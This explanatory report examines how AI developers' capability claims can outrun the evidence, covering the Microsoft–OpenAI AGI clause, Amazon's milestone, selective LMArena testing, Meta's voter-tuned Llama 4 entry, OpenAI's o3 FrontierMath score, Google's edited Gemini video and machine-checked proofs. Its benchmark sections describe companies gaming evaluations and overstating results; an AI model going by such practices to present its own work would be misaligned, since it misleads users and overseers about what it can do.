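Ding finds that, without such rewards, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, because a laboratory wouldn't accept the competitive disadvantage of issuing one unless it did enough good. But the advertising argument matters even when warnings are accurate, because a warning that also wins customers or investors may speed up the race and make an accident more likely.

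Ding's model doesn't include investors, who might pay more for a laboratory they infer is ahead. That could make advanced laboratories more eager to issue warnings. The model is also theoretical, and Ding says public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of the advertising argument. If talk of extinction raised the share price, the company should have emphasized it in the document it used to sell shares. Mowshowitz finds that the company downplayed it. His reading and the advertising argument can both be right only if the warnings attract people other than shareholders, such as safety-minded staff or business customers, or if lawyers insisted on more careful wording than the company would have chosen.

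Some of the people giving the warnings seem to believe them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk above 10% within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that the risk from current models was low, which does little to promote them. His colleague Samuel Marks said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. Sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate, however. Software makers could test the Mythos warning by examining the flaws it described, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from it, but there is no comparable test for an estimate of extinction risk.

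## Contracts that pay out when a capability milestone is reached

A capability claim usually makes money indirectly, by changing what investors and lenders believe. Under some contracts, though, a company gains money or rights directly when an AI developer reaches a stated milestone. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worked this way for almost seven years, with AGI as the milestone.

### OpenAI's board as judge

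Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI offered Microsoft a licence to some of its "pre-AGI technologies" in an announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. This provision was originally meant to stop such a powerful technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

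The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". But "most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages people earn, and an AI system might pass one of these tests years before another.

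OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because a clause in its contract with Microsoft would then have let it withhold its best technology. Microsoft had reason to deny that AGI had arrived, but it had no vote and would have had to sue. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft agreed to the clause because the company was so far behind in AI. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it couldn't use the clause lightly.

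### The $100 billion definition

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second milestone, "sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board could declare it reached if the company's AI could generate the maximum profits that early investors were entitled to. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that put those profits at about $100 billion.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft only required the AI to be able to generate $100 billion in profits to count as AGI. OpenAI didn't have to earn the money first, so the milestone was a financial forecast, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights before it received any of the profits.

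Most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in the Musk trial, that set this target. California Insider adds that the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four of those annual increases would have more than doubled it, even without inflation:

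$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion.

The longer OpenAI waited, the more profit its AI would have had to be able to generate, so OpenAI had another reason to declare early that it had reached the milestone. Microsoft still gained from denying that the milestone had been reached, and this definition gave it some power to do so because it had to approve the method for estimating the profits.

The two chief executives disagreed about AGI in ways that suited their companies. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, reports that Sam Altman suggested AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed "AGI hype" and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year (about three times the usual rate). Both men may have believed what they said. But Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI's business and would normally have gained from optimism about it, whereas the clause gave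 Nadella a reason to be sceptical instead.

Some OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of the world's economically valuable work, so the agent alone wouldn't obviously have met the 2019 definition. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a more conventional company. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and OpenAI refused. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, which would have pushed the milestone further away.

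### The expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose from one. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. If the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods if that hadn't already expired in 2030.

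OpenAI therefore still gained from declaring early, provided the panel agreed. The Decoder puts the revenue share at 20%, which would be about $7 billion of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026. But a rejection by the panel would have embarrassed OpenAI, which gave it a reason not to declare too soon.

Microsoft's position was more complicated, because it now held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion. Suppose a verdict had ended future payments worth $50 billion. OpenAI would have kept that money, and Microsoft's shares would have recovered 27% of it, or $13.5 billion, leaving Microsoft $36.5 billion worse off. If the verdict had also made investors more optimistic about OpenAI, Microsoft would have broken even at this increase in OpenAI's value:

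$36.5 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $135 billion.

That is 27% of the $500 billion valuation implied by Microsoft's stake. Independent confirmation of AGI could plausibly have had that effect, although the calculation leaves out the loss of exclusivity. A declaration would also have lifted limits on how much compute Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could therefore have gained as well as lost from AGI after October 2025.

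OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who would appoint the panel, what evidence the experts would see or how they would interpret the definition. It described the panel as verifying a declaration that OpenAI had already made, which protects Microsoft from a premature declaration but does nothing if OpenAI chooses not to declare anything. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

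### The end of the clause

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the milestone. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Willison quotes the new wording, which makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and Foley (2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies.

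The immediate cause was a dispute about cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can sell through any cloud company. Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, and it no longer risks losing OpenAI's payments because of a verdict about AGI.

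Declaring AGI no longer changes the contractual rights Microsoft and OpenAI have against each other. Microsoft still owns OpenAI shares, so like any shareholder it benefits from good news about the company. OpenAI could still use a declaration to impress investors, but not to stop paying Microsoft, so there is one less reason to distrust such a declaration.

OpenAI never used the clause, although it had a financial reason to. This is only weak evidence that money didn't influence its judgement, because declaring the milestone reached could have led to a long lawsuit. OpenAI could also get concessions from Microsoft just by keeping the possibility of a declaration open.

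### Amazon's redacted milestone

Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI also included a milestone, but its definition is blacked out in the published contract. Only a stock market listing or this milestone, called a "Mandatory Funding Event", could require Amazon to make its second payment of $35 billion.

Under the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the hidden trigger event, and Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares five business days later, subject to other conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the trigger as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". The documents show that OpenAI had to achieve something and report it, but not what it had to achieve or whether anyone else had to confirm it.

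The suggestion that the milestone was AGI comes from the press. While the companies were still negotiating the terms, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. After the companies signed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the alternative to going public as a "technological milestone", which could be AGI or something much narrower.

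Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's milestone wasn't AGI, but his statement could be true even if the redacted milestone was AGI, because Amazon's payment would have started at that point. His answer better fits the Microsoft clause, under which Microsoft's rights would have stopped at AGI.

The timing is better evidence that AGI was not one of the conditions. Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow within months "when certain conditions are met", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Companies that expected to meet a condition so soon were probably thinking of a stock market listing or a modest technical target, unless they had agreed on a definition of AGI that was very easy to meet.

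Amazon has since paid the whole amount, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it paid. A reader who knew only about the two triggers might conclude that OpenAI had reached the secret milestone, and perhaps that the milestone was AGI.

Amazon's $13.7 billion payment was probably voluntary. The contract let Amazon buy some or all of the shares at any time, but the triggers required it to buy all the remaining shares, and this payment covered only some of them. The main alternative is that a trigger had been met, but Amazon had to buy in stages because the law didn't yet allow it to buy all the shares.

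The final $21.3 billion is harder to explain. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The filing didn't yet oblige Amazon to pay, because payment wasn't due until at least five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement. Amazon may have chosen to pay early, or OpenAI may have reached the redacted milestone, so the payment is poor evidence of what OpenAI's AI could do.

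The hidden trigger would have mattered most if OpenAI had been in trouble, because the contract fixed the price at about $687.69 a share. If the shares had lost 20% of their value, the trigger would have made Amazon pay $35 billion for shares worth $28 billion. By meeting the milestone, OpenAI would have gained $7 billion at Amazon's expense when investors had become less confident in the company.

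### Which milestones are hardest to manipulate

A milestone that the developer alone declares is the easiest to manipulate, because the developer controls the tests, the interpretation and the timing. A loose definition, like the one from 2019, makes manipulation even easier. The other company can object, but a court would then have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

An expert panel takes the final decision away from the developer, but both companies can still try to influence who sits on it and what question it answers. The developer can also choose which results to submit. In a better version, each company would appoint the same number of experts, a neutral person would chair the panel, and the panel could run its own tests on the model. The companies would need to agree on those tests before either knew which result it wanted, though tests written years before the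 decision might turn out to measure the wrong thing.

Audited profits leave less room for argument, though still some, because accounting rules and an outside auditor limit what a company can report. A developer can delay spending to increase this year's profit, or count sales through partners differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A supplier can also increase the developer's sales by funding its customers. The "sufficient AGI" clause offered less protection because an auditor can't check what a company's AI could earn one day.

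Profits are also a poor measure of capability. A developer could earn $100 billion by selling advertising in an ordinary chatbot, and competition could keep profits low for a developer with a highly capable model. Nadella's test of 10% economic growth would be very hard for either company to manipulate, but growth depends on much more than one developer's AI and could come long after the technology that caused it.

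Hardware deliveries are the hardest of the four to fake. AMD's warrants for OpenAI depend partly on how many gigawatts of chips OpenAI buys, which both companies can measure. OpenAI could still order more chips than it needs to earn the shares, or the companies could delay a shipment. Deliveries show only that OpenAI has bought hardware. The warrants also require AMD's share price to reach certain targets, and an impressive capability claim could help raise the price.

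The contracts that are easiest to enforce therefore tend to depend on terms that provide little evidence of what AI can do. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on dates, mainly 2030 and 2032, which neither can bring forward or dispute. They also gave up the original protection, because Microsoft will still have a licence to AGI if OpenAI builds it before 2032, though other companies may have one too.

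## How capability claims come to say more than the tests show

Most capability claims are not tied to a contract that defines success. The company making the claim usually chooses the test, decides which results to publish and writes the description. At any of these steps, it can overstate the evidence without publishing false numbers.

### Publishing the best of many results

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them on a public ranking. Luck moves the scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of the true value. The developer publishes the highest score and says nothing about the other 19. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

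expected gain = 1.87 × 10 points ≈ 19 points.

The model hasn't improved. If the developer retested the winning version, its score would fall by 19 points on average. Publishing the better of two results would raise the score by about 6 points, and publishing the best of 50 would raise it by about 22.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers were able to do this on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

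The researchers used a script to collect about 5,800 of these contests from January to March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Models can be wrong about who trained them, and some of LMArena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT. But most of the Meta versions named Meta at least ten times. LMArena let developers withdraw a version without publishing its score.

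To estimate how much this raised scores, Singh and colleagues simulated model versions with an average score of 1200. Testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives 100 points for 10 versions, which conflicts with the main text.) LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as more people vote.

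The two figures are so far apart because they rest on different assumptions. LMArena's estimate covers only luck in the voting, as in the example of 20 equally good versions. In the researchers' simulation, some versions really are better than others. They also work out a case in which true quality varies by 20 points and luck adds another 6.3. The combined spread is about 21 points, and the best of 50 versions would score 2.25 times that above the average:

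2.25 × √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 47 points.

The paper puts the gain at 56 points instead of 47 because its shortcut formula gives results that are too high for numbers this small. About 43 of the 47 points are real, because the winning version is probably much better than the average one, although Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias. The other 4 would disappear in a new test. LMArena is therefore right that private testing can help a developer find its best model.

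That defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested. Even then, a rival that tested only one version is at a disadvantage. LMArena says any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, but the researchers found no academic laboratory doing so. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. A developer can use the scores to choose which version to release, and the public never learns how the others scored.

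Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes in the ranking, and they disclose this. To test their complaint on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but this also means that luck alone can move a model several places up the ranking.

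Developers can also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, graded the Arena-style questions, so the result may not carry over to the public ranking. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one test without getting better at another.

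#### Meta's Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". The score put Meta second in the ranking, but the experimental version wasn't the one people could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to please voters. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

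Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also changed its rules.

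The score of 1417 was real, and the announcement said which version had earned it. But the score appeared in a sentence about Maverick's performance relative to its cost, and customers couldn't get that performance from the model Meta was releasing. A reader who missed one qualifying word would have been misled, as with an investment of "up to" $100 billion.

### Scores that depend on how the company ran the test

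In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had solved more than about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, according to BusinessGhana.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. A score of 25% on the 180 problems OpenAI used means about 45 correct answers, and 10% on Epoch's 290 problems means about 29. With samples of that size, chance would normally produce a difference of around 4 percentage points, and the actual difference is 15.

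Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible explanations. OpenAI may have given o3 better software for working through the problems or more computing time, and it used a different set of problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had mentioned the computing time in December, saying the result came "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's, but headlines reported the higher one.

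The model had changed too. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate test of reasoning, also found the released o3 much weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. While OpenAI's December score was evidence of what it could achieve in its own laboratory with a lot of computing power, it was therefore a poor guide to what customers could buy four months later.

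#### Who paid for the benchmark

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, but most people didn't know this when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

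Critics worried that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, replying to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this. An outsider can't check a verbal agreement, so Epoch also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. If a model did far worse on those than on the rest, that would suggest it had seen the other answers. But 50 problems can reveal only large differences, because a model that normally scores 25% could easily score 6 points higher or lower on them by chance.

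The fall from 25% to 10% is weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well there too. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. The episode damaged trust because OpenAI had announced a record on a test it owned and hadn't told the public from the start that it owned it.

These scores are now out of date. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected FrontierMath after an audit led it to address errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar, so the old version had understated AI's ability at mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. More capable models have come out since.

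### Editing a demonstration

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, a person draws a duck, does a cup trick and makes hand gestures while an AI voice comments, apparently in real time. Many viewers concluded that Gemini could watch live video and hold a spoken conversation about it.

Google had given Gemini still images from the footage along with written prompts. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported this a day later, after Google confirmed it. In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. A Google blog post about the making of the video shows that Gemini had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. Recognising the game this way is much easier than recognising it from a moving hand.

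The video's YouTube description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, but it didn't mention the still images or the written prompts. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had made the video to show developers what they could build.

His answer turned a claim about what Gemini could do into a forecast of what products might do later. The forecast came true quite soon, and people can now talk to AI models about what their phone camera shows. But the video was still misleading in 2023, because customers and investors were comparing Gemini with the products OpenAI was already selling.

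### How much code AI writes

A company can also publish an accurate number that measures something different from what most people assume. The share of code that AI writes is the best-known example.

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions. His forecast was better than most because it had a number and a date, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

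By September 2025, AI wasn't close to writing 90% of the world's code. In October, Amodei said his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That may well have been accurate, but it's a much narrower claim than what most listeners heard in March. Anthropic's engineers aren't typical programmers, because they have early access to its best models and strong reasons to use them. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast was roughly right for them but too early for programmers in general.

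Even inside one company, the claim that AI writes 90% of the code can describe very different situations. A team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand might start using AI to produce another 9,000 lines of tests and temporary scripts that it wouldn't otherwise have written. AI would then write 90% of the team's code without replacing any of the original work. Another team might give AI 900 of its 1,000 lines and write only the hardest 100 itself. It would also report 90%, but AI would have taken over most of the writing.

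Neither team has become ten times as productive. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest on design, meetings, reviewing and finding faults. If AI removes nine-tenths of the writing and changes nothing else, it saves 27% of their time:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.4.

The same share of AI-written code could mean a much larger speed-up if AI also does the designing and reviewing, or a smaller one if engineers have to spend longer checking its work. Companies also count AI-written code differently. When Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, it meant code that engineers had then reviewed and accepted, so autocomplete suggestions could count.

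Investors usually want to know how much more work a company gets done with the same staff. To find out, the company would have to measure how long comparable projects take with and without AI, which is slower and more expensive than counting lines of code. AI developers that sell coding tools have less reason to pay for such a study if the line count already sounds impressive.

### Solutions that already existed

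Sometimes a test result is genuine but is described incorrectly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified 10 of the problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" problems.

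Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, when Bloom's site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the mathematical literature and found published solutions to the problems. Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's post, which he later deleted, presented a successful search as a mathematical discovery.

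Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet". But Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, hadn't come across the solutions, so finding them was useful. Olson also took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". A false claim about what a model has done is evidence of how carefully the company describes its results, but only weak evidence of how good its next model will be.

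Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. Erdős had conjectured that, however you arrange points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with many more such pairs. OpenAI says the construction relies on algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics far from geometry. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

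OpenAI had asked Gowers for that comment, and he later belonged to a group that advised the company on releasing its results. These ties matter less than they would if his opinion were the only evidence, because OpenAI published the proof and mathematicians with no connection to the company could check it for mistakes.

### Why machine-checked proofs are hard to exaggerate

OpenAI went further in August 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company also provided versions of its proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. On 6 October it released a far larger collection, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science.

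In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about a puzzle in which each of a large number of dots must be given one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two dots, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find. Khot conjectured that when the best colouring satisfies only nearly all of them, even telling the puzzle apart from one in which every colouring breaks almost all the rules is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

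The result also matters for practical tasks. Many of these, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many of these tasks, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard method gives.

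#### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. The proof is a long series of steps in the same language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The kernel runs the same checks whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model.

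People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the company says it does, a point SiliconANGLE (2026) makes about the August results. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a company could then describe it as a solution to a famous problem, much as Weil misdescribed the Erdős results. But the definitions and the theorem are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can compare them with Khot's conjecture without following the proof.

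The Lean version turned out to be important because the argument was almost unreadable, and without it mathematicians might have needed months to find out whether the proof was right. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, so she had no reason to flatter OpenAI for proving it first. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and described its central construction as completely new and bizarre.

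The usual ways of exaggerating a result don't work well for proofs. Publishing the best of 20 benchmark scores misleads people because luck contributes to the score, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it. If OpenAI's model had failed a million times before it found this proof, the theorem would be just as true. Computing power raised o3's score on FrontierMath, but it can't affect whether each step of a proof follows from the last.

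The problem's age also helps, because Khot stated his conjecture more than 20 years before the proof, so OpenAI couldn't adjust the target to fit what its model had produced. Many specialists had tried and failed to prove it, so the proof, unlike the answers to the ten Erdős problems, is very unlikely to have been sitting unnoticed in an old paper. Researchers took even the rumours seriously. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before the AI proof appeared.

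#### What the proofs leave open

OpenAI provided Lean versions of only some results in the October release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) marks which results have one and quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning is more careful than Weil's post a year earlier, and it means readers should check for a Lean version before trusting another result in the collection as much as the Unique Games proof.

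The size of the release depends on how you count. Aaronson writes of 372 results, while Epoch AI counts more than 700 proofs, probably because OpenAI groups related papers together. In the parts that Fortnow lists, 103 groups contain 188 papers, and at that rate 372 groups would contain about 680. Both numbers are accurate, but a journalist who wants the more impressive one can choose the larger.

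A list of solved problems also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the ones the model failed to solve. To measure a success rate, somebody has to choose the problems before seeing the results. Epoch AI now does this with a benchmark of Erdős problems. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch separately lists solutions that came from larger budgets or from other people, partly because a published solution may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat it without solving the problem. OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems in the benchmark, so Epoch has to watch for this with every model trained since.

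Machine-checked claims should become more common, at least in mathematics. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a great deal of work, but AI can now do much of it. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that this is changing mathematics. Companies can check software in a similar way when they can state exactly what a program must do.

Most paid work has no standard this clear. Nobody can write "this model can do an accountant's job" as a theorem, because people disagree about what the job includes and how many mistakes are acceptable. The Unique Games proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, but much weaker evidence that it can manage a project or advise a client. AI developers need a lot of revenue from such work to pay for the compute they have ordered, so an investor can accept the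 proof and still have good reason to question a forecast that cites it.

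## Evidence on whether financial interest changes what companies claim

Two of the best-known exaggerations about AI, Meta's Llama 4 score and Google's Gemini video, came from companies that pay for most of their AI out of advertising profits, so companies evidently exaggerate even without circular financing. It's harder to find out whether circular financing makes them exaggerate more.

### What a direct test would need

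A researcher would have to show that a developer's claims become more optimistic as its funding from suppliers rises, while its AI stays equally capable. The obvious design compares a developer that takes a supplier's money with one that doesn't, before and after the deal. As an invented example, suppose that developer A forecasts AGI by 2030, signs a deal with a chip maker, and then forecasts it by 2028. Over the same months developer B signs no deal and moves its forecast from 2030 to 2029. If independent tests show that the two developers' models improved equally, the estimated effect of the deal is

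(2030 − 2028) − (2030 − 2029) = 1 year.

This would be very difficult in practice. Suppliers invest in developers that are making progress, so money and capability tend to rise together. Executives know about a deal months before they announce it, so the announcement date doesn't cleanly separate claims made before the deal from those made after. There are also only a few leading developers, and the two largest independent American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have several supplier-investors.

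No study seems to have tested whether financial interest changes what AI companies claim, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest evidence is about other people with something to sell.

### Ordinary companies that talk about AI

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 listed US companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured "AI talk" by counting AI-related words in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls, where companies present their quarterly results, and by using a language model to pick out passages about the company's own AI work. Li measured "AI walk" as the share of a company's jobs that involved AI, according to employees' résumés.

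Companies that talked more about AI also employed more people to work on it, but mainly because large, well-funded companies do more of both. When Li compared each company with its own past, more talk didn't predict more AI staff over the next two years, although it had before 2019.

That doesn't prove exaggeration, because in the 2025 paper Li kept only statements about current AI investment, and a company that has already hired its AI staff may not need to hire more. Li's later conference poster, *AI Washing*, is more convincing because it measures plans instead and reports the same result.

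To study motive, Li ranked chief executives by how much their wealth changed when their company's share price moved by 1%, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT launched. Afterwards, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at companies in the top group than at those in the bottom group, while the AI share of their jobs rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations more.

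The poster also reports that on earnings calls within a week of a planned share sale, companies talked much more about AI without adding AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk about seven times as much as usual. The usual reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in talk was small, at 0.2% on the share price over three days. (The paper gives "0.25 basis point", which is about a hundred times smaller and probably a slip for 0.25%.) For a company worth $10 billion, 0.2% is $20 million, compared with about $140 million near a planned share sale.

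A company might have an innocent reason to talk about AI just before it sells shares, because the money might be for an AI project. The lack of hiring counts against this explanation, unless the company spent the money on chips or software. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites research by Anand and colleagues that, like *AI Washing*, found inflated AI claims concentrated just before share sales.

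The same paper is less persuasive about China, where the number of listed companies mentioning AI in their quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. The paper infers that some of this growth must be exaggeration because real use of AI couldn't plausibly have grown so fast. But ChatGPT came out in that period, and a company that first used AI in 2023 had a good reason to start mentioning it.

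Studies of text may also miss some exaggeration. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* points out that a company can write cautiously but exaggerate in its slides and promotional graphics. This matters more for AI developers than for most companies, because much of their publicity consists of demonstrations.

#### What investors do with the talk

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 earnings call transcripts and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* quotes a Goldman Sachs finding that only 10% of the companies discussing AI quantified its effect on particular uses, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings.

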